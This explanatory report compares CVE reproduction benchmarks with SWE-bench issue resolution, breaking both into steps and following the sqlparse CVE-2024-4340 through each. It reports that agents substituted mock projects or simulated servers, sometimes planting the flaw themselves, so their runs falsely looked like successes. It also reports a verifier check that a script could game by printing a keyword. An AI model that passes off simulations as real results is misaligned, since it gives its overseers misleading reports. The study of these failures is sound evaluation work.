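# CVE Reproduction and SWE-bench Issue Resolution: The Steps Each Demands and the Steps They Share

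## What are CVE reproduction and SWE-bench issue resolution?

CVE reproduction and issue resolution are two software maintenance tasks that researchers now use to test AI agents. In both, the agent starts with a program's source code and a written description of a problem in the program. In CVE reproduction, the agent has to show that a known security flaw exists by making the affected version of the program misbehave as described. In issue resolution, the agent has to edit the code to fix the problem.

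A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could exploit. A CVE (short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an entry, with its own identifier, in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. An AI agent here is a language model that can act through tools such as a command line. The software around the model, called an agent scaffold, provides these tools and runs the actions the model outputs.

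The two tasks look similar because both require an agent to work in hundreds of thousands of lines of unfamiliar code, sometimes with only a sentence or two of description. Whether they require the same abilities depends on their steps. A step is a part of a task that has its own product, such as a working build, a code location, an input or an edit. SWE-bench has the clearest definition of issue resolution, and CyberGym has the clearest definition of reproduction.

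### Issue resolution on SWE-bench

On GitHub, a site that hosts much of the world's open-source code, users write issues to report bugs or request features. A developer can respond with a pull request, a proposed set of changes that often includes new tests, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark in *SWE-bench* from these records. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each change, and dropped cases where no test went from failing to passing or the software would not install and run. That left 2,294 tasks.

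For each SWE-bench task, the model receives the issue text and a snapshot of the whole repository before the fix. It submits a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change. The grader applies the patch and runs tests that the model has not seen. Some are fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the original code and pass once the bug is fixed. The others are pass-to-pass tests, which already passed on the original code and are rerun to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The task counts as solved only if every test passes.

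A typical task has far more tests for existing behaviour than for the bug fix. Each task has at least one fail-to-pass test, which checks that the bug is gone, and 60% of tasks have exactly one. The average is 9.1, in large part because of outliers, the largest of which has 1,633. A median of 51 further tests check that the rest of the program still works.

The SWE-bench grader accepts any patch that passes the tests, without comparing it to the developers' patch. It grades only the patch. An agent may well write a reproduction test along the way (a test written from an issue report to show the reported bug), but it earns no credit for that. The task definition also doesn't require the model to run the program. In the first experiments, the model read files selected by a keyword search and wrote its patch without executing anything.

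Developers write the tests in real projects with one particular fix in mind, so a test can be so specific that it rejects a good solution. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) lists this as a known fault of the original SWE-bench, along with vague issue texts and environments that are hard to set up. OpenAI worked with the SWE-bench team on a cleaner version, SWE-bench Verified, which Digital Applied (2026) describes as 500 issues that people have verified to be solvable.

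Other versions include SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Pro. Lite is a 300-task selection of more self-contained problems, mainly bug fixes. By contrast, Pro's problems come from actively maintained repositories and involve large edits across several files, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

### CVE reproduction on CyberGym

Public vulnerability reports often contain only a description. Anyone who wants to confirm the flaw must then construct a triggering input, which is a file, message or call that sets off the vulnerability. The literature calls this a proof of concept, or PoC. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which human security experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report, and much longer when they had no usable triggering input.

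CyberGym contains 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, including well-known ones such as FFmpeg, OpenSSL and cURL. Most of the projects are written in C and C++. The vulnerabilities are memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not access. They come from OSS-Fuzz rather than the CVE catalogue. OSS-Fuzz is a Google service for fuzzing, which means running programs on huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. But CyberGym's main setting replicates the position of someone who has just read a CVE entry, so it fits the definition of CVE reproduction well enough.

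In that setting, the agent receives a description of the vulnerability, the source code from before the patch, and a compiled copy of the unpatched program. The description has a median length of 24 words and covers such things as the flaw's type, root cause and approximate location. The agent can submit an input, read the exit code and the program's output, and try again. It finally hands in the triggering input, which may be anything from a few bytes to over a megabyte, without having to change the program.

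CyberGym's descriptions are probably better than many real reports. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite them from the messages developers attached to their patches, and removed cases where the message contained too little information about the flaw. An agent can therefore mostly trust that the 24 words it receives are relevant.

A C program can overrun a piece of memory and keep running with no visible error, so Wang and colleagues compiled each program with a sanitizer, a set of checks that stop the program with a report when it makes, for example, an illegal memory access. The grader then runs the input on two builds of the program. The input must crash the unpatched build but not the build with the official patch. The first run shows that the input triggers some flaw. The second ties the crash to the flaw that the patch fixed, since an input that relies on another bug will usually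 still crash the patched program.

The second run mattered in practice. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues counted 759 agent-produced inputs, across 60 projects, that crashed the patched build. These inputs failed as reproductions of the described flaw, but a grader that tested only the old build could have counted many of them as successes. Of the 759, 35 still crashed the latest version of the software and led to the discovery of nine previously unreported vulnerabilities.

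CyberGym also has four difficulty levels, which differ enough that a score means little without the level. At level 0, the agent has to find the vulnerability without a description, which GPT-4.1 did in only 3.5% of cases. Level 1 is the main setting. Level 2 adds the crash's stack trace, a list of the functions that were running when the program stopped, and level 3 adds the official patch and the patched code.

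Both benchmarks require localization, which means finding the file, function or lines responsible for a bug or vulnerability. Reproduction also depends on reachability, which is whether, and by what path, outside input can cause a given piece of code to run. For example, a function may mishandle malformed data, but that data can't trigger the bug if the program rejects it before the function runs. Wang and colleagues present this as their main contrast with SWE-bench, where the necessary change is often local, whereas a triggering input must get from the program's entry point to the faulty code.

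Reproduction ends once the program misbehaves as described. Full exploitation goes further by turning that misbehaviour into something an attacker wants, such as running unauthorized code.

Other projects define the job a little differently. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses 200 actual CVE entries from 29 C and C++ projects and sets two tasks on the same vulnerabilities. One is to produce a triggering input that makes the sanitizer report the right type of flaw at the expected place, and the other is to write a patch that compiles and stops a known triggering input from working. CVE-GENIE is a system of cooperating agents that tries to reproduce a vulnerability from its CVE entry. ReproBench is another benchmark for reproducing known vulnerabilities.

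### The size of the raw material

Lee and colleagues compared their tasks with SWE-bench's, and the table below adds CyberGym's figures to theirs. The reference patch is the known good fix that comes with each task.

| | SWE-bench (mean) | SEC-bench (mean) | CyberGym (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the report or description | 195 | 921 | 24 |
| Files in the codebase | 3,010 | 563.6 | 1,117 |
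| Lines of code | 438K | 482K | 387,491 |
| Lines edited in the reference patch | 32.8 | 17.3 | 7 |
| Files edited in the reference patch | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1 |

The codebases are about the same size. SEC-bench's projects have slightly more code than SWE-bench's but less than a fifth as many files, so their files average roughly 850 lines, compared with 150 in SWE-bench. An agent that opens whole files will fill its context window much faster in SEC-bench's C projects, but file length may make little difference to one that searches for names and reads a few dozen lines at a time.

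The reports differ far more, and their length doesn't reliably show how much they help. SEC-bench's 921 words typically include sanitizer output with detailed crash information and call stacks. SWE-bench's 195 words come from a user, who may know exactly what is wrong or may only have noticed an odd result. CyberGym has only 24 words, but they originate with the developers who fixed the flaw. This row of the table is therefore a weak basis for ranking the three benchmarks by difficulty.

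Fixes for vulnerabilities tend to be small, often an added check on a boundary or a value. SEC-bench's mean patch length is about half of SWE-bench's. CyberGym's figure of 7 lines is a median, so it isn't fairly compared with SWE-bench's mean of 32.8, because a few enormous patches (the longest in SWE-bench is 5,888 lines) can raise a mean without changing the median. Patch length reflects the agent's work only when the agent has to write a patch. Reproducing a vulnerability may take an elaborate input even when the fix is a single check.

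### Scores in late 2026

Both benchmarks were very hard when they appeared. In 2023, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of SWE-bench's issues when given files found by the keyword search. By 2025, Lee and colleagues reported that the best systems scored above 60%. In June 2026, a table R&D World compiled from the laboratories' own documents listed Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified and Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%. Models have somewhat more room to improve on SWE-bench Pro, where Anthropic's September system card lists Fable 5.1 at 81.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 64.6%.

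Reproduction scores rose similarly, but in less time. In Wang and colleagues' 2025 experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced 17.9% of CyberGym's vulnerabilities, and GPT-5 reached 22.0% on a 300-task sample when it could reason at length. Mythos 5, released in June 2026, scored 83.8%, according to CodingFleet's review of the model. By November, according to 机器之心's *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), a Chinese report on AI agents in cybersecurity, scores above 80% had become common on CyberGym and similar leaderboards for both open and closed models.

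Anthropic has since stopped reporting CyberGym "due to saturation", and one of its replacements is ExploitGym. ExploitGym gives the agent an input that triggers the vulnerability, which CyberGym's agents had to produce themselves, and asks for a full exploit. Coding benchmarks have changed too. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) compares Fable 5.2, released in November, with its rivals on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether the maintainers of open-source software could accept a patch as it stands. Fable 5.2 led with 49.1%.

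*CyberGym* and *SEC-bench* tested models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so their success rates reflect what models could do in 2025. Their findings about where agents got stuck may hold up better, though Mythos 5 presumably has no trouble with some of the obstacles that stopped those models.

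## What steps does each task demand, and how many are shared?

The two task definitions break down into ten steps. Agents rarely take them strictly in order and may return to the code several times after failed attempts, but each step produces something that a later step can use.

| Step | Product in CVE reproduction | Product in issue resolution | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the report for clues | Names and symptoms to search for | Names and symptoms to search for | Shared |
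| 2. Obtain the affected version and get it running | A build that fails visibly | An editable copy with working tests | Partly shared |
| 3. Search and read the repository | Knowledge of the relevant code | Knowledge of the relevant code | Shared |
| 4. Locate the responsible code | The place where the program goes wrong | The place to change | Partly shared |
| 5. Work out how outside input reaches the fault | A path and a condition | None | Reproduction only |
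| 6. Construct the input | A triggering input | None | Reproduction only |
| 7. Decide what correct behaviour is | None | A rule for what the program should do | Resolution only |
| 8. Edit the code | None | A patch | Resolution only |
| 9. Run, read the output and revise | A reason why the last input failed | A reason why the last patch failed | Shared |
| 10. Meet a final check that the agent cannot fully see | An input that passes the two-build check | A patch that passes hidden tests | Partly shared |

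The last column is a judgement from the task definitions, and experiments on single steps could overturn parts of it.

A step counts as shared if both tasks need the same product from it, the same knowledge to make that product, and the same kind of feedback on its quality. If only some of these match, the step is partly shared. One test is whether two agents working on the same bug, one on each task, could use each other's notes. Notes on how the repository is organised would save either agent the same work. An input that triggers the bug would help the agent fixing it to test a patch, but that agent would still have to write the patch.

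By this count, the two tasks share three steps (1, 3 and 9) and partly share three more (2, 4 and 10). Steps 5 and 6 belong to reproduction, and steps 7 and 8 to resolution. Each task therefore requires eight of the ten steps, six of which also occur in the other task in some form.

Step 2 is only partly shared because reproduction requires a running program and SWE-bench doesn't. For a C program, a reproducer also usually needs a build with a sanitizer, while a fixer who runs the program mostly needs the project's tests to run.

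In step 4, the reproducer looks for the place where the program goes wrong, and the fixer looks for the place to change. These are often the same function, but they differ when a developer chooses to reject bad data several calls before it does damage.

Both agents face a hidden check in step 10, so neither can be sure it has succeeded. A reproducer on CyberGym may have triggered the wrong crash, and a fixer on SWE-bench may have misjudged what the developers consider correct behaviour.

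Counting step 9 as shared is the most generous judgment in the table. Reading an error message and forming the next guess seems to take much the same skill in both tasks, but the feedback is less reliable in issue resolution. A crash is a clear signal in CVE reproduction, while a fixer whose own tests pass may have written the wrong tests. A stricter reader could call the step partly shared, which would leave only two fully shared steps.

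### One bug taken through both tasks

sqlparse is a Python library that splits up and reformats SQL, the language of database queries. According to sqlparse's *Parsing heavily nested list leads to Denial of Service* (2024), the project's own advisory on the flaw now catalogued as CVE-2024-4340, a heavily nested list makes the library's parse() function fail with a RecursionError. Python limits how many function calls can be open at once, by default to about 1,000, and raises this error when a program goes past the limit. If a web server passes its users' text to sqlparse and doesn't catch the error, a user may be able to knock the service over.

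The bug suits a comparison because *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) uses it as the running example for CVE-GENIE, a system for reproducing CVEs. Although sqlparse isn't one of SWE-bench's 12 projects, its repository has the parts of a SWE-bench task: a written report, a fix, and a test that came with the fix.

Step 1 is the same for both agents. The advisory gives them the function's name, the input's shape and the error type, which is more than many reports contain.

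For step 2, the reproducer can use any version before 0.5.0. CVE-GENIE installed 0.4.4, the last affected version, with a single package-manager command. A fixer needs the source repository, because the fix is a change to it, and will also want the project's test files.

Both then read the code from parse() to flatten() in sql.py, which completes steps 3 and 4. The library sorts SQL's words and symbols into groups, which can contain other groups. flatten() lists everything in a group and calls itself for each group inside, so each level of nesting adds another open call. The failure happens in flatten(), and the official fix changes the same file, so step 4 looks more shared for this bug than it would for many others.

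The reproducer now has to explain how text from outside gets to flatten() (step 5). GCVE's *GHSA-2M57-HF25-PHGG* (2024), a vulnerability database's copy of the advisory, includes the stack trace from the failure. parse() looks for matching brackets and creates a group for each pair. Each new group is immediately converted to text, which calls flatten(). Nothing along this path checks that the SQL is valid, so brackets alone can trigger the failure if they nest more deeply than Python's recursion limit allows. A fixer could write the official patch without knowing any of this, as long as it knew that flatten() can recurse too far.

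After that, step 6 is easy. The input is text with enough nested brackets, which a short script can generate. This step can be harder for the C programs in CyberGym, where the input may have to pass for a valid image or font file before the faulty code runs.

The fixer has the harder decision, because sqlparse could defensibly handle such a list in several ways (step 7). Uriya Yavnieli of the software company JFrog, who reported the flaw, suggested limiting flatten() to a depth of 100 and raising the library's own error, SQLParseError, beyond that. Another option was to leave the library alone and expect programs that call it to catch the RecursionError. In the discussion under sqlparse's advisory, Yavnieli agreed that this would be enough, but pointed out that servers such as Apache Superset and Home Assistant used sqlparse without catching the error. Their developers probably didn't know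 it could occur. A third option would be to rewrite flatten() to handle any depth. The maintainer, Andi Albrecht, chose a smaller change, so that sqlparse now catches the RecursionError itself and raises SQLParseError instead.

The edit (step 8) is short. The Linux distribution Debian applied the fix to an older version of the library, and Debian's *Package* page for it lists nine lines added and five removed in sql.py, plus 16 lines of tests. Yavnieli's proposal was about as short, but the code in the advisory has an indentation mistake and would not run as printed. Knowing what the program should do (step 7) is therefore separate work from editing it correctly (step 8).

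In step 9, both agents run the nested-list input and read the output. The reproducer needs a RecursionError raised inside sql.py, while the fixer needs a SQLParseError instead, with the older tests still passing.

The two tasks differ at step 10, the final check. Suppose a grader used CyberGym's two-build check and tested only whether the program stopped with an error. The nested list stops version 0.4.4 with a RecursionError, but it also stops version 0.5.0 with a SQLParseError unless the calling program catches it, so the grader would reject a valid reproduction. For this bug, the check has to recognise the type of error.

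CVE-GENIE's agents ran into a related problem when they wrote their own check. Their first version looked for the word "RecursionError" in the output of a failed run, so a script could pass by printing the word and exiting with an error. Python also normally prints the original error when a program replaces it with another one, so this check would probably have accepted the fixed library too. Feedback from a second agent led to a new version that confirmed the installed library was older than 0.5.0, caught the exception itself, and checked that it came from sql.py.

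A fixer would face a test like the one in Debian's copy of the project's test suite. It lowers Python's limit to 100 open calls, parses a deeply nested list, and passes only if the library raises SQLParseError. It fails on the code from before the fix, which makes it a fail-to-pass test, and the older tests in the same file would serve as pass-to-pass tests. The test is quite strict. Yavnieli's depth limit, with the indentation corrected, would protect a server that runs with Python's normal limit, but it would almost certainly fail this test because Python would reach its 100-call limit before flatten() had counted to 100. A rewrite that parsed the list successfully would also fail, because it would raise no error.

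Albrecht's decision on correct behaviour didn't last long either. According to the changelog in sqlparse (2026), version 0.5.3 handled recursion errors more generally, and version 0.5.4, in November 2025, introduced a maximum nesting depth of 100 after all, along with a limit of 10,000 tokens. Three weeks later the project had to correct these limits because the library silently returned nothing when a statement exceeded them. The limits can also affect legitimate users. dbt Labs' *SQL parse*, a documentation page for the data tool dbt, advises people with large or complex queries that they may need to adjust them. In August 2026, version 0.6.0 fixed another way for deeply nested statements to tie up a server.

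The reproducer's work on this bug ended with the first report, while the fixer's continued for more than two years. Albrecht ended the project in November 2026, citing the growing number of security reports, particularly those from automated vulnerability research. This case suggests that step 7 can be a large part of the work even when the patch is nine lines long, though one library can't establish a pattern.

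### How published systems divide the work

Developers of AI agents had already split both tasks into similar pieces. CVE-GENIE has four modules, which run one after another.

The Processor downloads the source code of the latest affected version, the CVE description, the patch and any security advisories. A language model then condenses these into notes for the agents that follow. This covers step 1, but with more help than an agent gets in CyberGym's main setting. For sqlparse, the advisory already contained a working input, and CVE-GENIE only had to confirm that it worked, so the run is weak evidence about steps 5 and 6.

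The Builder handles step 2 and some of step 3. Its first agent explores the repository with read-only tools and writes down what a successful setup should look like. Ullah and colleagues added this agent because projects' own instructions were often wrong or incomplete, and agents that went straight to installation kept missing these problems. A second agent carries out the plan. A third reads the logs and checks for cheating, such as a mock-up in place of the real project or a vulnerability planted by the second agent.

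The Exploiter produces the triggering input, packaged as a script, and has its own critic. If no published input exists, its agent has to analyse the code and develop one, which covers steps 4, 5 and 6.

The last module, the CTF Verifier, writes a program that checks whether the reproduction worked. Its name comes from capture-the-flag contests, in which a successful attack reveals a hidden string. One agent writes a check that prints such a string only if the script triggers the vulnerability. The agent may not alter the script. The system then runs the check, allowing up to five attempts, and a critic looks for weaknesses like the one in the first sqlparse check. CyberGym comes with this work already done.

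The verifier also allows CVE-GENIE to handle flaws that cause no crash. In one example, a web application let people delete data without permission. The verifier stores a dataset, runs the script, and checks whether the dataset is gone. A sanitizer report can show that something is wrong after a crash, but here the reproducer has to know that the correct behaviour is to forbid the deletion. Step 7 in the table therefore belongs to resolution alone only when a crash is enough to show the flaw. For flaws in a program's logic, reproduction also requires a small part of that step, although the CVE entry will usually supply the necessary knowledge.

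Ullah and colleagues ran CVE-GENIE on 841 CVEs published between June 2024 and May 2025. It reproduced 428 of them, about 51%, at an average cost of $2.77 each. Dividing the work mattered for the models of the time, because OpenAI's o3, working alone, could not complete the whole process, including the check, for any CVE. Models have improved a great deal since. In *Mastermind*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) reproduced 84.5% of 200 CyberGym vulnerabilities with GPT-5.5 and a separate model that planned each attempt. The benchmarks differ too much for a direct comparison, but 51% is not a reliable estimate of the present limit.

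SEC-bench is the closest precedent for putting both tasks in one list. Lee and colleagues built the benchmark with three specialised agents that work in sequence under a manager. The builder produces a build script, a list of dependencies and any changes the code needs to compile. The exploiter then produces a triggering input and the commands to run it, and the fixer produces a patch. The exploiter failed far more often than the other two. The fixer tests its patch by rerunning the exploiter's input, so the output of step 6 in one task is used in step 9 of the other. The agents had full bug reports and, where available, the developers' own fixes, because their job was to prepare test cases.

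*Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025) surveys 242 studies and identifies five phases of issue resolution. Preprocessing builds a searchable representation of the repository, localization identifies the code to edit, and repair writes candidate patches. Validation tests the candidates, and selection picks one to submit. Like the ten steps, these phases are defined by function and don't have a fixed order.

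*Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) applies an older seven-phase scheme to 80 systems submitted to SWE-bench Lite and Verified. The scheme has similar phases, plus one for breaking the task into subtasks and another for reproducing the issue, a step SWE-bench leaves optional. Earlier repair benchmarks such as Defects4J supplied tests that expose the bug, but Martinez and Franch note that SWE-bench doesn't, because developers rarely have such a test when a report comes in.

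These schemes differ from the table in two main ways. Both surveys include a phase for choosing among several finished patches, which the table omits because neither task requires more than one attempt. None of the four schemes has a phase for deciding what correct behaviour is. A few individual systems do treat this decision separately. Jiang and colleagues, for example, list inferring intent as SpecRover's special feature. Most developers seem to treat the decision as part of repair, perhaps because many issues state the expected result outright. In the sqlparse case, the hardest choice came before anyone wrote any of the patch, which is a good reason to keep the decision separate.

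### How the count depends on the list

The number of shared steps depends on how the steps are listed. If the list had only four steps (understand the problem, set up the program, produce an answer, check the answer), the two tasks would look identical.

Dividing the steps more finely can raise or lower the percentage that are shared, even though the agents' work stays the same. Splitting step 3 into four steps (finding files, searching for names, reading functions and tracing their callers) gives a list of 13 steps, of which six are shared, or 46%. Suppose step 3 stays whole and the split falls on steps 5 and 6, which only reproduction requires. Step 5 becomes two steps (finding the path and finding the condition), and step 6 becomes three (matching the file format, getting past the program's checks, and choosing the values that set off the fault). This list also has 13 steps, but only three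 are shared, or 23%.

A count of steps also wrongly gives each one the same weight. Du and colleagues scored each reproduction attempt by the furthest milestone it reached. In one set of runs, GPT-5.5 had eight independent tries at each of 200 vulnerabilities, with no separate planner, and reproduced 126. Of the other 74, only four ended before CyberGym's server had accepted an input. In 50, the best input was accepted but caused no crash, and in 20 it caused the wrong crash.

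So the agent nearly always had something to submit, but its submission often missed the fault. These milestones can't show whether the agent misread the code, misunderstood the path or built the input badly, because one milestone covers both finding the path and constructing the input. They do suggest that an agent can complete most of the milestones and still be far from reproducing the vulnerability.

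## Does the agent have to build the project?

The agent usually doesn't have to build the project. SWE-bench and CyberGym both provide software that is already installed or compiled, so an agent's score on either barely measures step 2, obtaining the affected version and getting it running. An agent that has to reproduce a vulnerability starting from the CVE entry must do this step itself, and many attempts have failed at it.

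### What a build involves

Building turns source code into a program that runs. *CXXCrafter* (2025), which presents an agent for building C and C++ projects, divides the work into resolving dependencies (finding the other software the project needs), compiling the code, and linking the compiled pieces. Python code usually needs no compiling, but it needs a suitable version of Python and of every package it imports.

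Before building the project, the agent has to choose the right version of it. If a reproducer installs the newest release, the flaw has probably been fixed, and then no input will trigger it. The agent can't tell whether the input or the build is at fault, and may spend the rest of its budget revising an input that would have worked on the vulnerable version. A missing package can similarly mislead a fixer by making a test fail even when the patch is correct.

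Compiler options also matter because they switch on the sanitizer. Lee and colleagues cite earlier studies in which more than half of attempts to reproduce bugs failed, even with detailed instructions, unless the compiler options, library versions and operating system matched exactly. Some vulnerabilities also need more than one running program. *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification* (2025) gives the example of CVE-2025-0665, which needs two containers (isolated environments with their own software), one for the vulnerable program and one for a web server it contacts.

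Mistakes in a build often show up late. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a package installer can report that the installation worked, but not that the version suits the project. In the paper's example, an agent setting up a project called DataHub successfully installed version 17 of Node, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. But this version had dropped an old hashing method that DataHub's web interface relied on, and nothing failed until seven commands later.

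Most CyberGym projects are written in C or C++, which makes them particularly hard to build. *BuildBench* (2025) attributes this difficulty to unmaintained projects, build systems with many external dependencies, and uninformative compiler errors.

### What the benchmarks supply

SWE-bench tasks now normally run in a container made for the repository, with the dependencies fixed at known versions and the tests ready to run. *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents* (2025) objects that such benchmarks leave out configuration altogether.

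In *Dockerless*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how much this preparation helps a fixer. They ran four models on three versions of SWE-bench, first in the prepared containers and then in a bare Linux system that held only the repository. Without the preparation, the models resolved 7.1 percentage points fewer issues on average and 13.9 points fewer in the worst case. GPT-5.4 lost only 3 to 4 points. The agents could still run commands in the bare system, so some may have installed what they needed, while others may have fixed the code without running it. The averages don't separate these cases, but in either case a strong model could resolve nearly as many issues without a prepared build.

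A reproducer has no such choice, but in CyberGym Wang and colleagues have already done the compiling.

### Starting from a CVE entry

CVE-GENIE does have to set up the software. Ullah and colleagues call this the most complex and time-consuming step, because CVE entries and security advisories don't explain how to install the affected project. To choose a model, they tried six on 60 CVEs from 56 projects in 18 programming languages and checked the results by hand. The best, OpenAI's o4-mini, set up the project for 32 of the 60 CVEs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually stopped before finishing, and Qwen 3 often described the commands without running them.

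These were cheap models from 2024 and 2025. Ullah and colleagues left o3 and other expensive models out of this trial because one CVE could cost $10 to $20, so 32 of 60 probably wasn't the best result possible at the time.

Agents kept making the same mistakes. When they couldn't install the real project, they built a simplified mock-up instead. They also installed the latest version of a package rather than the vulnerable one, or assumed that a server was running because they had typed the command to start it. When a second model reviewed the logs, the agent could usually correct small mistakes in one round, but mock projects persisted even after five rounds of criticism.

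A mock project is worse than a failed installation. The agent can write a flaw that matches the CVE's description into the mock project and then trigger it, so all the later steps appear to succeed even though the agent has never tested the real program.

CVE-GENIE produced working setups for 32 of the 60 CVEs, and valid triggering inputs for 16 of those 32. The two steps had nearly the same success rate, 53% for setup and 50% for triggering inputs. More CVEs failed at setup (28) than at the triggering input (16) partly because setup came first and was attempted on all 60.

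Setup also accounted for most of the chance variation between attempts in the 25 runs that Ullah and colleagues reviewed. One run failed because the agent had changed the system's search path for programs, and a fresh attempt at the same CVE succeeded.

In CVE-GENIE's trial on 841 CVEs, 198 failures came from exceeding the limits of $5 and 45 minutes. About 80% of those were cost overruns. The agents got stuck on the build in roughly 41% of them and on the triggering input in the rest. They never managed to build Discourse, a program for running online forums, because its installation guide was on an outside website they couldn't open.

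CVE-GENIE's success also varied with the type of software. It reproduced 73% of the CVEs in libraries and frameworks, 45% in web applications, and 18% in desktop programs. A library may take one command to install, as sqlparse did, while a web application can need a database, a configured server and user accounts before anyone can test the flaw. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) tested three agents on 80 CVEs and found a similar gap. The agents handled simple library flaws well but consistently failed when several components had to run together and the attack required logging in. Setup is a likely reason for the gap in both studies, though these results cover the whole reproduction process and the vulnerabilities also differ in other ways.

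### Starting from a CVE number alone

*ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave its agents only the CVE's number. The benchmark, published in September, contains 30 vulnerabilities in firmware, the software built into devices such as routers and cameras. Five models attempted each one three times, for 450 runs in total. A language model graded each run in six phases and had to cite a file or a log line for any points it awarded.

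| Phase | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Gather information about the vulnerability | 15 |
| Obtain the right firmware | 15 |
| Unpack it | 15 |
| Find the vulnerable program inside | 15 |
| Get that program running | 20 |
| Trigger the vulnerability | 20 |

The best of each model's three attempts averaged 13.9 of 15 points for gathering information, 3.7 of 20 for getting the program running, and 2.8 of 20 for triggering the vulnerability. Most of the points for triggering came from writing an input meant to trigger the vulnerability rather than from making it work on the real program. Only eight of the 150 CVE-model pairs earned a nearly full score for triggering, and five of those eight involved GLM-5.2.

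In 204 runs (45.3%), the agent demonstrated the vulnerability on a simulation, such as a small server it had written with the same flaw. The simulated work earned no points, but a reader of the agents' reports could easily have mistaken many of these runs for successes. CVE-GENIE's agents had done the same thing with mock projects, and newer models still do it.

Sometimes the agents didn't try to get the real software. For one Xiaomi vulnerability, 14 of the 15 runs assumed that the firmware was unavailable and built a mock server without looking for it. The other run found the firmware on Xiaomi's download site. He et al. often saw agents take this shortcut with command injection, a type of flaw in which an attacker's text runs as a command, because a short Python script is enough to imitate it.

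Firmware is harder to work with than source code. The agent has nothing to compile, so it can't add a sanitizer by changing a compiler option. It must find the exact file the manufacturer released, which may be encrypted or no longer online, and then work out which of the many programs inside contains the flaw. These programs are usually compiled for a different processor from the agent's, so the agent has to imitate the device in software, a technique called rehosting. Even then, a program may stop immediately because it lacks settings that the real device stores in a memory chip.

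Agents triggered the vulnerability on real firmware in 16 runs, most of which avoided the worst of these difficulties. In six runs, the test computer happened to have the same type of processor as a Xiaomi router, so the router's program could run directly. In another six, the agent started a version of MikroTik's router software made for virtual machines. Only four runs, all by GLM-5.2, got a program working by imitating a different processor and writing substitutes for the missing parts of the device.

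ReproBench's success rate of about 5% is a poor guide to how often current agents could reproduce CVEs in ordinary open-source projects. The five models tested did not include Mythos 5, which had come out in June. Runs cost only $0.89 on average, and GPT-5.5 stopped after an average of four minutes. Technical failures left 81 of the 450 runs with no session record, although the study's analysis of failures lists only 15 such cases. Only 55 of GPT-5.5's 90 runs have complete records, which makes its low score hard to interpret.

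### Why SEC-bench found building easy

Lee and colleagues found building the easiest of the three steps in constructing SEC-bench, with a success rate of 81.7%. They credited the projects' well-organised documentation, whereas Ullah and colleagues had found that project documentation was often wrong.

The two groups' agents had very different starting points. Lee and colleagues narrowed 38,201 database entries to 4,836 that had enough documentation, and adapted configuration files from OSS-Fuzz for the projects. They then prepared containers with the dependencies each project needed and kept only cases with a sanitizer report, which left 898. The builder agent started work only after these steps. CVE-GENIE's agents had to discover the dependencies themselves, often for web applications that OSS-Fuzz doesn't cover.

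The two findings are compatible. An agent that starts from a nearly complete recipe for a C project has a much easier job than one that starts from a folder of source code in any of 18 languages. The groups also meant different things by difficulty, since Lee and colleagues compared success rates while Ullah and colleagues mainly described how much time and how many commands setup took.

A project that builds well enough for reproduction may still not be ready for issue resolution. When *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) extended CyberGym to cover finding, triggering and patching a vulnerability, each task needed a build that crashes under a sanitizer and a second build that runs the developers' own tests.

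The first selection produced about 1,400 candidate vulnerabilities. About 200 failed a check that both versions compiled and that the known triggering input passed the two-build check. An agent then had to find, build and run each project's tests, which eliminated about 400 of the remaining 1,200. The main reasons were compilation errors the agent couldn't fix, tests it couldn't find, and excessive changes to the build scripts. Human reviewers rejected about a quarter of the rest, leaving 615 tasks in the benchmark. The pipeline has kept running since, and the total is now 920.

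All 1,200 candidates already had a working build for reproduction, but a third of them didn't yield a usable build for testing patches. OSS-Fuzz's scripts are meant to compile the main program with a sanitizer, and tests often need more packages. These failures are good evidence that step 2 is only partly shared. They don't show that the test build is harder in itself, because OSS-Fuzz had already done most of the work on the reproduction build, and some projects failed because the agent couldn't identify suitable tests.

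Many of the vulnerabilities also came with environments as old as Ubuntu 16.04, where current agent scaffolds won't run. Shi and colleagues had to move those vulnerabilities to a newer system and repeat the two-build check.

### Is setup one skill?

Several benchmarks now test agents on setting up ordinary projects, with no vulnerability involved. Li and colleagues ran their system, HerAgent, on four of them in November 2026. The table gives its results with GPT-5.4 for the best of three attempts and for the three attempts taken separately.

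| Benchmark | Projects | What counts as success | Best of three | Single attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExecutionAgent-Bench | 50 in 14 languages | The expected numbers of tests pass, fail and are skipped | 80.0% | 64.0–70.0% |
| SetupBench (part) | 54 in seven languages | A command chosen for the project reports success | 90.7% | 68.5–75.9% |
| Repo2Run-Bench | 420 in Python | The tests can run, or the test tool can at least find them | 94.0% | 75.2–86.0% |
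| Installamatic-Bench | 40 in Python | At least one test passes | 92.5% | 75.0–90.0% |

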